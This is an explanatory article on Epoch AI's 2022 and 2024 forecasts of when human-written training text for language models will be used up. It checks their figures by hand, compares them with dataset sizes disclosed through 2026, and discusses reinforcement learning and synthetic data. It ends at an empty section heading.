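# Epoch AI's forecast of when training text runs out, its 2024 revision, and the comparison with peak oil

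## The 2022 forecast that good text would run out before 2026

Developers train language models on text written by people, and each generation of models has used more of it. The largest high-quality datasets grew from about 100,000 words in 1992 to about a trillion in 2022, according to the newsletter article *Will We Have Enough Data?*. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and four colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI models and uses it to make forecasts, estimated when developers would run out of text. They concluded in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

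In 2024, Epoch AI revised the forecast's median date to 2028. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote both papers, compared the hunt for text to a "literal gold rush" in an interview that Fortune (2024) carried. The best-known forecasts that a resource will run out are the twentieth century's predictions of peak oil, the point after which oil production would decline.

The 2022 paper uses "running out" to mean that the largest training dataset has grown to equal the data stock, which is all the text that a developer could train on. Dataset size counts only different text, so a second pass over the same pages adds nothing. The authors forecast the year when the largest dataset would equal the stock. After that year, datasets can no longer grow at their old pace, only as fast as people write. Progress could still continue, because the text remains available for the next model, and developers can run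 more passes over it, turn to poorer text or have models write new text. By the authors' reading of the research, about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years had come from training on more data, so they thought AI progress might slow.

### Why larger models need more text

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word on average. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the process takes. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, the compute C is therefore

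C = 6ND

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a large model that sees little text and a small one that sees a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made more than 400 small training runs to find the best split. As the summary page *Chinchilla* relates, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Putting N = D/20 into the first equation gives C = 6D²/20, and so

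D = √(20C/6)

Under this compute-optimal rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. DeepMind's test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same compute.

Until then, developers had followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which put most of any extra compute into parameters. Under those laws, ten times the compute required less than twice as much text, so text had looked plentiful. It no longer did under the new rule, which required about 3.2 times as much text for the same increase in compute. The explainer *Thoughts on Chinchilla* describes an industry-wide shift to smaller models trained for longer.

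In a 2022 post, "chinchilla's wild implications", the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that training data would soon become the bottleneck. According to the Epoch paper, nostalgebraist estimated that there was only enough high-quality text to train a compute-optimal model up to 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, or about 112 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues set out to estimate when the text would run out, which required projecting both demand and supply over time.

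### Demand

Epoch made two projections of demand for training text, the simpler of which extends past growth. From a database of more than 200 training datasets, Epoch had estimated that language datasets doubled in size every 15.8 months (with an interval of 11.2 to 20.9 months), or roughly 69% growth a year. The largest dataset in October 2022 held 2 trillion words.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) warn that this trend is likely to mislead because it rests on an abnormally large rise in compute over the preceding decade. To allow for this, the second projection takes an earlier Epoch forecast of the compute available to the largest training run in each future year and uses the square-root rule to estimate how much text that compute would use. The compute forecast was very uncertain, and in some of its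 scenarios spending on compute rose as high as 1% of GDP. For language, the two projections are nearly the same in the first years and diverge later.

### Supply

For text of low quality, meaning mostly whatever people post online, the authors made five estimates and combined them:

| Basis of the estimate | Median, trillions of words |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 96 |
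| Indexed websites | 221 |
| YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 |
| Number of internet users times the words each writes | 2,010 |
| All digitally recorded speech | 146,000 |

The combined range runs from about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, and the authors say they trust the models behind its upper end least. They say that one rich company such as Google could very likely get about 100 trillion words, and that all the technology companies together hold 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort over many years to record every text message, phone call and video meeting.

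The high-quality estimate is much smaller and has a much narrower range, and the 2026 date depends on it. The authors count text as high-quality if it has passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper, years of editing for a Wikipedia article, or upvotes on Reddit for a web page. To see what such text consisted of, they looked at three datasets that developers had used for large models. About half of the text came from web pages and social media, 15–20% from books, and 10–20% from scientific papers, with less than 10% each from code and news.

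They then counted the parts that they could count.

- **Papers.** There were an estimated 114 million English-language papers on the web in 2014, and the authors added 50% for growth since. At about 6,000 words each, this gives up to 1 trillion words; the low end is 0.6 trillion.
- **Books.** Amazon's and the Internet Archive's collections suggested 10 to 30 million digital books of 100,000 words. Averaging this with an estimate from yearly publishing gave 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words. Of the publishing figure, the appendix remarks: "But I don't trust this estimate."
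- **Code.** Public GitHub repositories came to somewhere between 21 and 65 terabytes. After an allowance for stored old versions, the authors put the code at 0.32 to 4.2 trillion "words".

The low ends add up to 1.5 trillion words and the high ends to 7 trillion. The authors assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30–50% of a good dataset, so they multiplied the sum by two to three. The result was 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing at 4–5% a year in line with the world economy.

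This method includes filtered web text, the largest ingredient, only through the assumed percentage and doesn't count it separately. The 9 trillion is thus the size of the largest dataset a developer could assemble using the 2022 recipe. The authors mention that a developer could exceed it with a good automatic way of picking useful pages out of the much larger low-quality stock. They later changed their minds for a similar reason. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that the group had become less sure how much it mattered to train only on high-quality text.

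### The dates, and a check by hand

Comparing each demand curve with each stock gave the following dates for when the stock would be fully used. The dates are medians with 90% intervals, in decimal years, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

| Stock | From the past trend | From expected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55–2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
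| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

The best guess for high-quality text was therefore 2024. Both intervals end just before 2026, so "before 2026" was close to the latest date in the model's forecast range.

The published median for the trend projection, mid-2024, does not match the paper's central figures. Growing from 2 trillion words to 9 trillion takes 2.17 doublings. At 15.8 months each, that is 34 months from October 2022, which gives August 2025, about a year after the published median. If the stock also grows by 4–5% a year, the crossing moves to the end of 2025. Even with a doubling time of 11.2 months, the fast end of the interval, the crossing falls in October 2024. To get mid-2024 from the central growth rate, the stock would have to be about 4.9 trillion words, near the bottom of the published range. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference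 in the paper.

The hand calculation only just supports the forecast that good text would run out before 2026, and it justifies less confidence than the published interval implies. If the stock is 17 trillion words, the top of the range, the text runs out in about November 2026, more than a year after that interval ends.

The compute date holds up better. Nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, the amount of text that the rule gives for a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So by about the end of 2023, a training run was large enough to need the entire estimated stock under the rule, very near the median date of 2024.1. This checks only the compute, since developers need not follow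 the rule, although Epoch AI later estimated that the largest datasets contained tens of trillions of words.

### What the authors claimed and what others repeated

The paper words its main result in five ways. High-quality text will run out "likely before 2026" according to the abstract, and "between 2023 and 2027" according to the list of key points. In the analysis, it will "almost surely" run out before 2027 if trends continue. The discussion gives "by 2027" and the conclusion "by 2026". All five are compatible with the table, but they express different degrees of confidence, and none gives the median. In 2024, Epoch AI summarised the old forecast differently again, as full use by 2024.

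The paper lists eight limitations of its forecast, all of which would make the date later. On the demand side, models might need less text to reach the same performance, compute might grow more slowly, a better scaling law might call for less data, and models that learn from both images and text could draw on both stocks. On the supply side, synthetic data (text that models write) could make the stock "virtually infinite", economic changes such as self-driving cars could produce new kinds of data, rich companies or governments could pay for more data, and better filters could extract good text from bad sources. The list omits the possibility that developers might train small models on more text than the forecast's scaling law prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run, which would make the date earlier.

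To show that scaling laws can be wrong, a footnote in the paper says that the 2020 rule called for five times more data with each tenfold increase in compute, and the 2022 rule for only three times. But by the exponents in *Chinchilla*, the 2020 rule increased parameters fivefold and data less than twofold. The only correction to the scaling laws that the paper could draw on had therefore raised the demand for text.

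The blog post is blunter than the paper. Its opening summary says that all the conclusions rest on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that trends in data use and production will continue and that there will be no major innovation in data efficiency. It ends by giving a probability of about 20%, which is not in the paper, that a shortage of training data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This figure is the geometric mean of estimates from some of Epoch's staff. It is consistent with the near-certainty that good text would be fully used by 2027 only if running out would probably not matter much, and that does seem to have been the view inside the group. A comment under Epoch's announcement of a dashboard of AI trends describes a "soft consensus" that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, because model-written text and better data efficiency would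 make up for the shortage. The commenter adds that this was more intuition than rigorous research.

The date was repeated more widely than the rest of the forecast. MIT Technology Review, in a passage that Digital Scholarship reproduces, wrote that the usual training text might run out "as early as 2026", and the New York Times, quoted by HealthExec, wrote "as soon as 2026". Both phrases make 2026 the earliest date, when in the model it was roughly the latest. The Daily Beast's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI Flouted Ethics to Harvest Data*, which retold the Times story, also dropped the word "high-quality" and described companies as running short of publicly available data by 2026, although the paper had forecast that this larger stock would last until at least 2030.

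Some accounts were more careful. The Conversation included the condition that current trends continue. *Will We Have Enough Data?* noted that the margins of error were large and listed several of the limitations, but neither account gave the 20% figure.

Stanford HAI's summary differed most from its source. It reprinted the blog post's table with its intervals and wrote that computer scientists could deplete high-quality language data by 2024, but left out both the 20% and the remark about unrealistic assumptions. The report appeared in April 2024, so this meant the text might run out within months. That same week, Sevilla told Quach that AI companies would not really feel the shortage until the end of the decade at the earliest, and that Epoch was preparing a new paper with updated estimates.

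## The 2024 revision that moved the date to 2028

Epoch's new paper came out in June 2024 under the same main title as the old one. Villalobos and colleagues moved the median date for using up the stock of text to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They kept the old definition of running out but raised their estimates of both the stock and demand. Their estimate of the stock grew about thirtyfold because they now counted well-filtered web pages in full and allowed for training on the same text more than once. The higher estimate of demand offset part of this increase.

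### The new stock

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text by adding up books, papers and code. For the 2024 revision, it started with all the text on the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. To estimate the number of pages, it took 100 words whose frequency it knew from a large sample of clean web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. By comparison, Common Crawl has only 75 billion distinct addresses. One clear weakness of the method is that the counts came from Google's interface for programmers, and the ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words.

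The rest is multiplication, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token.

| Step | Calculation | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 250 billion pages × 7,000 ÷ 4 | about 440 |
| The same, as the paper's simulated median | | 510 (130–2,100) |
| Text good enough to train on | 10–40% of 510 | 51–204 |
| Effective stock, with credit for repetition | × 3–5, at the midpoints | about 400 |

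The last row has to be calculated with the geometric midpoints, 20% and 3.9, because the ordinary averages, 25% and 4, would give 510 trillion tokens again. The paper's chart shows about 400 trillion, but Villalobos and colleagues give 300 trillion in the blog post, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If demand grows as fast as they expect, the extra 100 trillion would last four months.

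### The new demand

The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by spring 2024 held 12 trillion tokens (Databricks's DBRX) and 15 trillion (Meta's Llama 3). OpenAI and Google had not published figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Epoch AI inferred a figure of about 13 trillion from estimates of training compute.

From there, Epoch repeated its two projections from 2022 and gave them equal weight in a single forecast. One extends the past growth of training datasets, now estimated at 2.4 times a year, and the other is based on expected compute. The two agree closely until about 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money slow growth in the compute-based projection.

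The median date is easy to check. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the largest dataset reaches 400 trillion after 3.7 years, at the beginning of 2028. Starting from 10 trillion, it gets there in mid-2028. Epoch AI also estimates that training a model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times its estimate for GPT-4. Under the compute-optimal rule, that much compute calls for 408 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the 400 trillion figure.

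### Quality: how much of the web is good enough

The limited supply of curated text, such as books and papers, had held down the 2022 estimate. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether models need curated text at all. They took Common Crawl, dropped pages that were not in English, removed spam and boilerplate with simple rules, and deleted duplicates. They also excluded Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-known sources of good text. The language filter removed about half of the original documents, and the whole process removed nearly 90%, leaving five trillion tokens.

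The team then trained identical small models on this text and on The Pile, a popular collection of web pages, books and papers. Averaged over six tests, a model with three billion parameters scored 59.8% after training on the web text and 57.9% after training on The Pile. A model with one billion parameters scored 56.2% and 53.4%. Models trained for longer, on 350 billion tokens, matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The margins and the models were small, but for the forecast, filtered web text only had to match curated text. If it does, the number of books no longer limits the stock.

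According to the blog post, this finding raised the estimate of good text fivefold. The paper's figures imply a tenfold increase, to about 100 trillion tokens (20% of 510 trillion). The share looks reasonable, since Penedo and colleagues kept 25% of their English text after filtering and deduplication, which is near the middle of Epoch's range.

Later work suggests that the usable share depends on how much compute a developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. Small models did better on filtered text. On the smallest sample, models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter, and such models also gained from extra pages with the words in random order.

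The samples held at most 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will start to outperform text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 20 times the compute at which Epoch expects the stock to be fully used, so filtering should still help in 2028 and the 10–40% cut remains reasonable. With much more compute, though, developers could use the text they now throw away. Using all of the web instead of 20% would multiply the stock by five, enough for another 1.8 years of growth in demand.

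### Repetition: what another pass is worth

The 2022 forecast did not account for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured that benefit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using more than 400 training runs with models of up to 8.7 billion parameters trained on up to 900 billion tokens. They held model size and compute fixed and varied how much of the text was distinct. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss (its error in predicting unseen text) only 0.5% higher than the same-sized model trained for one pass over 178 billion.

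From these runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that a repeated dataset is equivalent to:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Training on the text four times is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen times is equivalent to having 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however many passes are made. Epoch's multiplier of 3 to 5 therefore corresponds to about three to six passes, which is cautious by this formula.

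The caution was justified, because the formula treats further passes as useless at worst, when they can be harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each additional pass does more damage than the one before, and that the damage is greater for larger models. Their law adds a penalty to the loss that, in its simplest version, grows with R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of compute, their law gave an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Muennighoff's gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the resulting model predicted text less well. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

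*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct check on Epoch's multiplier. It compares models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four or five passes, which makes the whole dataset worth 2.5 to 3 times its size. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes, which raises the multiplier to 5.5.

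For compute-optimal models, then, the right multiplier is probably at the bottom of Epoch's range or slightly below it. Replacing 3.9 with 2.5 or 3 would bring full use forward by four to six months. Better training methods may offset this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues repeated data, used larger models with stronger regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that limit overfitting), and pooled several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, the combination needed 5.17 times less data than their baseline.

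Epoch also multiplies the quality share by the repetition factor as if they were independent. They probably aren't, because a developer short of good text can either repeat the best of it or accept worse text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) recommends loosening the filter rather than repeating a small set too often. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German-language models, found that repeating a densely filtered set kept helping well beyond the fourth pass and beat training on new but randomly chosen text.

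The evidence has a larger gap in model size. No model in Muennighoff's experiments had more than 8.7 billion parameters, while a compute-optimal model for 400 trillion tokens would have 20 trillion parameters.

### Overtraining brings the date forward

An appendix to the 2024 paper covers overtraining, which the 2022 list of limitations had left out. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. Developers pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and the cost of running it grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

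Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That is 214 tokens per parameter, about ten times the compute-optimal ratio. The training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the compute-optimal ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. This larger model would have performed somewhat better and needed less than a third of the text, but it would have used more than three times as much compute to generate each token.

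Overtraining has a limited effect on the date because, for a given amount of compute, the text required grows only with the square root of the overtraining factor. Overtraining by a factor of five means five times as many tokens per parameter but requires only √5, or 2.2, times as much text. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that brings full use forward by about 11 months, in line with the paper's date of 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025.

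To estimate how far developers might overtrain, Epoch AI built a simple model of a company that sells tokens and divides its compute between training and running its model. The best policy depends on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. One plausible pair of values gives almost no overtraining, another about five times, and a third about 100 times. Epoch AI considered five times reasonable but kept the compute-optimal case as its main forecast, partly because the most expensive models tend to be the least overtrained. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on the same text as a larger Llama 3 model and had nearly 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. The main forecast still isn't purely compute-optimal, because half of it extends the historical growth of datasets, which includes Llama 3.

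### Why thirty times more text bought only four years

When demand grows by a constant factor every year, the time that extra text buys depends on the logarithm of the increase. Growth of 2.4 times a year is 0.38 factors of ten, so a stock 30 times larger lasts

log₁₀(30) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 3.9 years

longer. That matches the move in the published median from 2024 to 2028. In 2022 the authors had put the growth of datasets at about 1.7 times a year, or 0.23 factors of ten, and at that rate the same increase would have bought about 6.5 years. The faster growth estimate thus cost the forecast about two and a half years.

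The table below shows when training would fully use each of several stocks of text, starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and assuming the stocks don't grow.

| Effective stock, trillions of tokens | At the 2022 growth rate (1.7 times a year) | At the 2024 growth rate (2.4 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2027.9 | 2026.5 |
| 300 | 2030.0 | 2027.7 |
| 400 | 2030.5 | 2028.0 |
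| 1,000 | 2032.3 | 2029.1 |

At the new rate, the tenfold uncertainty about the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years, so the published interval can run to 2032 only if demand growth slows, as it does in the compute-based projection. The authors estimate that adding private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that this would delay full use by only about a year and a half, even if developers could overcome the legal and privacy obstacles.

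Both the level of demand and its growth rate had risen. On the 2022 trend, the largest dataset in April 2024 would have held about 5.5 trillion tokens, but Llama 3's held nearly three times that. The larger stock therefore delayed the date by less than the published medians suggest. Calculating by hand from the 2022 paper's central figures gives August 2025, and the revision moved the date less than two and a half years beyond that.

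### What the authors expected to happen next

Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably get past the limit. They thought the most likely ways were synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data such as images, and more efficient use of text. They described their arguments for the first two as mostly qualitative. Their best quantitative evidence was for efficiency, where the compute needed to reach a given performance was falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year, though they did not know how much of this came from needing less data. They also argued that AI companies were spending far more on compute than on data, and could shift their budgets if text became scarcer than compute.

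Even without new sources, a developer could keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger. The authors explored this with a toy model in which the part of the loss that training can remove is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as parameters increase and one that shrinks as text increases:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

In a compute-optimal model, the model-size and data terms of the loss are about equal. If the text stays at 300 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the model-size term disappears and the data term stays the same, so their sum can fall by about half at most. In ordinary scaling, this sum falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, so halving it takes about 100 times more compute. Larger models trained on fixed text can therefore deliver about as much improvement as a 100-fold increase in compute would in ordinary scaling before progress levels off. Getting there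 would take 100 to 1,000 times more actual compute, which Epoch AI estimates would mean three to six more years of slowing progress.

The toy model treats all 300 trillion tokens as fresh, although that figure was already raised to account for training on the same text more than once. The later experiments make this doubtful because repeated text does more damage to larger models. Chai and Xiong estimated that, with a fixed amount of distinct text, adding compute beyond a certain point made their models worse, however they divided it between parameters and passes over the text. But they trained without weight decay. Kim, Kotha and colleagues used strong regularisation and found that the loss kept falling as their models grew.

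## What happened to training data by late 2026

The 2022 forecast's limit of 9 trillion words, adjusted for the growth it allowed for, comes to about 12 trillion tokens by spring 2024. Databricks reached this figure with DBRX, released on 27 March 2024, and Meta passed it three weeks later with Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The forecast's two median dates were 2024.1 and 2024.5, one before these releases and one after, so datasets reached the supposed limit very close to the predicted time.

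The text did not run out, though. A year later, according to Epoch AI's table of training datasets, Meta used 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3. Even the top of the 2022 range, 17 trillion words, comes to only about 24 trillion tokens by then. The 2022 estimate of supply was probably too low, since filtering the indexed web at roughly the rate Penedo and colleagues measured leaves more than 100 trillion tokens. Repeated data could also explain the gap, because developers often include repeats in their token counts and three passes over the 2022 stock would be enough to produce Qwen3's figure, but this is much less likely.

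The demand estimates were more accurate. The projection from expected compute was nearly right, but the one that extended past growth was too low. Its central figures give about 9 trillion tokens for April 2025, and Qwen3, released that month, was trained on four times as many. Its published median date of mid-2024 matched events only because it was about a year earlier than those figures imply.

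Published dataset sizes are not always in the same unit. Epoch AI's table lists DBRX at 9 trillion, apparently in words, and Llama 3 at 15 trillion, in tokens, so Llama 3's dataset looks 67% larger than DBRX's when it was 25% larger. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which republishes the figures, gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. Tokens also differ between models. *Motif 3* (2026) lets a single token cover several words, and estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by the count of other recent models. Llama 3's dataset still exceeds the 2022 limit when converted to words, at about 12 trillion.

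### Disclosed datasets stopped keeping pace

The period in which the 2024 forecast expects training text to run out has not ended, so it is too early to check the predicted date. The forecast's growth rate is easier to check. The last column of the table below shows how large training sets would be if they had grown from Llama 3's size by a factor of 2.4 a year.

| Model | Date | Disclosed size, trillions of tokens | Projected largest dataset |
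|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama 4 (text and images) | April 2025 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 47 |
| Solar Open | January 2026 | 19.7 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | by June 2026 | 33 | 99 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 115 |

The projection was exactly right for a year, but then the disclosed dataset sizes levelled off while the projection rose to about 150 trillion tokens in December 2026. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from The Decoder, and DeepSeek's own description gives "more than 32T". Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it then trained the successor, Kimi K2.5, on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and other media. The total is about 30 trillion if the two datasets don't overlap.

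The slower growth rate from 2022 now fits these figures better. It gives 22 trillion tokens for December 2026. Qwen3's 36 trillion is 1.6 times that amount but less than a quarter of the newer projection. If 36 trillion is still the largest dataset and growth of 2.4 times a year resumes, training would use the full effective stock of 400 trillion in about September 2029. At the 2022 rate, it would take until mid-2031. Both dates are later than the forecast's median of 2028 but well inside its interval.

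One entry in Epoch AI's table contradicts the plateau: 150 trillion tokens, listed without a derivation, for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The same row lists training compute of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this by 150 trillion tokens and by six operations per parameter per token gives 5.4 billion parameters, close to the roughly 5 billion that the model uses for any one token. Epoch AI therefore probably inferred the dataset size from an estimate of compute. Such a figure counts every repeat and any text the model generated during training. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, the table lists only 23 trillion tokens. If all 150 trillion tokens were distinct human text, growth at 2.4 times a year would have used up the stock in about September 2026.

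### The largest models

The plateau has been observed only among companies that publish their dataset sizes, and most of these are not the ones with the most compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI probably used about a hundred times as much for GPT-6 Astra. The New York Times put the figure at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, based on estimates from Epoch AI, according to the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). An overview on Epoch AI's site, which may predate that estimate, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

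The known hardware details roughly support the higher figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, apparently meaning Nvidia's older H100. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the performance of a newer-generation chip at about 1.7 times that of an H100, so 100,000 of them would be equivalent to about 170,000 H100s.

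OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so the amount of training text can only be estimated as a range. The compute-optimal rule gives 58 trillion tokens for 10²⁷ FLOP. Overtraining the model with *k* times the optimal number of tokens per parameter multiplies this figure by √*k*, while compute used for other kinds of training lowers it.

| Share of 10²⁷ FLOP spent on the text dataset | Compute-optimal | Overtrained 10 times | Overtrained 100 times |
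|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 58 trillion tokens | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |
| Half of it | 41 trillion | 129 trillion | 408 trillion |

The projection's 150 trillion tokens and the whole effective stock of 400 trillion both fall well within this range, so one of the closed laboratories could already have reached full use without anyone outside knowing. The right-hand column could be right. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han write that the leading models are up to 100 times overtrained, though they give no source.

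DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how ambiguous the ratio of training tokens to parameters has become. It had about 670 tokens for each parameter in use, 34 times the compute-optimal ratio, but only 21 when all its parameters are counted, which is almost exactly compute-optimal. The original rule came from models that use every parameter for every token, so it doesn't show which count to use here.

Compute alone gives a better-founded check. Training a compute-optimal model on the full stock of text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, starting from late 2026, a single run would be large enough to use the full stock in early 2029, about a year after the forecast's median date.

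### Reinforcement learning

Both of Epoch's forecasts assumed that training with more compute would require more text. Reinforcement learning has weakened that link. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. People have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but the model writes the text it learns from.

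According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, developers trained DeepSeek's R1 model to reason using an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. That is on the order of a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human-written one.

The shift showed up in how OpenAI used its compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra compute improved its models more in the stage after the main training on text, and under market pressure it probably didn't wait to learn how to scale that stage up. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, and it apparently did. A growing share of compute may therefore go to training that needs very little new human text. But checkable answers are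 easiest to find in mathematics and programming, and a model still has to learn language from ordinary text before it can attempt the problems.

### Synthetic data

Some developers now put model-written text into the main dataset as well. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a dataset of 19.7 trillion tokens, of which open models wrote 4.5 trillion, or 23%. The synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training. Upstage used synthetic text because Korean text was scarce. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens of general English text and only 1.1 trillion of Korean. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, describes two ways of producing synthetic text. One starts from existing documents and generates reasoning problems and records of software agents at work. The other generates text to cover a list of topics.

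According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered the web pages in its training data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content". This is compatible with training on text generated on purpose, because a developer can choose the topic of that text and check the result. Nobody has done this for the auto-generated pages on the open web.

Forecasting when training text will run out requires knowing how much human text a synthetic token replaces, which can't be worked out from the amount of synthetic text developers use. The compute needed to generate that text is easier to estimate. In August 2024 Epoch AI considered a developer who uses an existing model to write the training text for a new model trained with ten times the compute. The existing model can improve its output by reasoning step by step. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this improved output about as much as a tenfold increase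 in training compute, but also required about ten times more compute per answer.

The sum can be checked with the operation counts behind C = 6ND. If the new model has N parameters, a compute-optimal generator with a tenth of the compute has N/√10. Writing a token costs two operations per parameter, times ten for the reasoning:

2 × 10 × N/√10 ≈ 6.3N

Training the new model on that token takes 6N operations. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. Compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles in about five months, a modest delay for avoiding a shortage of text.

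The volume of synthetic text isn't an obstacle either. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year, as much as Qwen3's entire dataset. Its quality remains uncertain. Epoch AI warns that checking answers is less reliable outside fields such as mathematics and coding, that a model may only be able to reproduce the kinds of text it has already learned, and that too much synthetic text could make later models worse, a failure known as model collapse. In 2024 Epoch AI had estimated the cost of one method but had not yet seen anyone use it successfully to train a leading model, and it left synthetic data out of its numerical estimate.

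### Better selection of existing text

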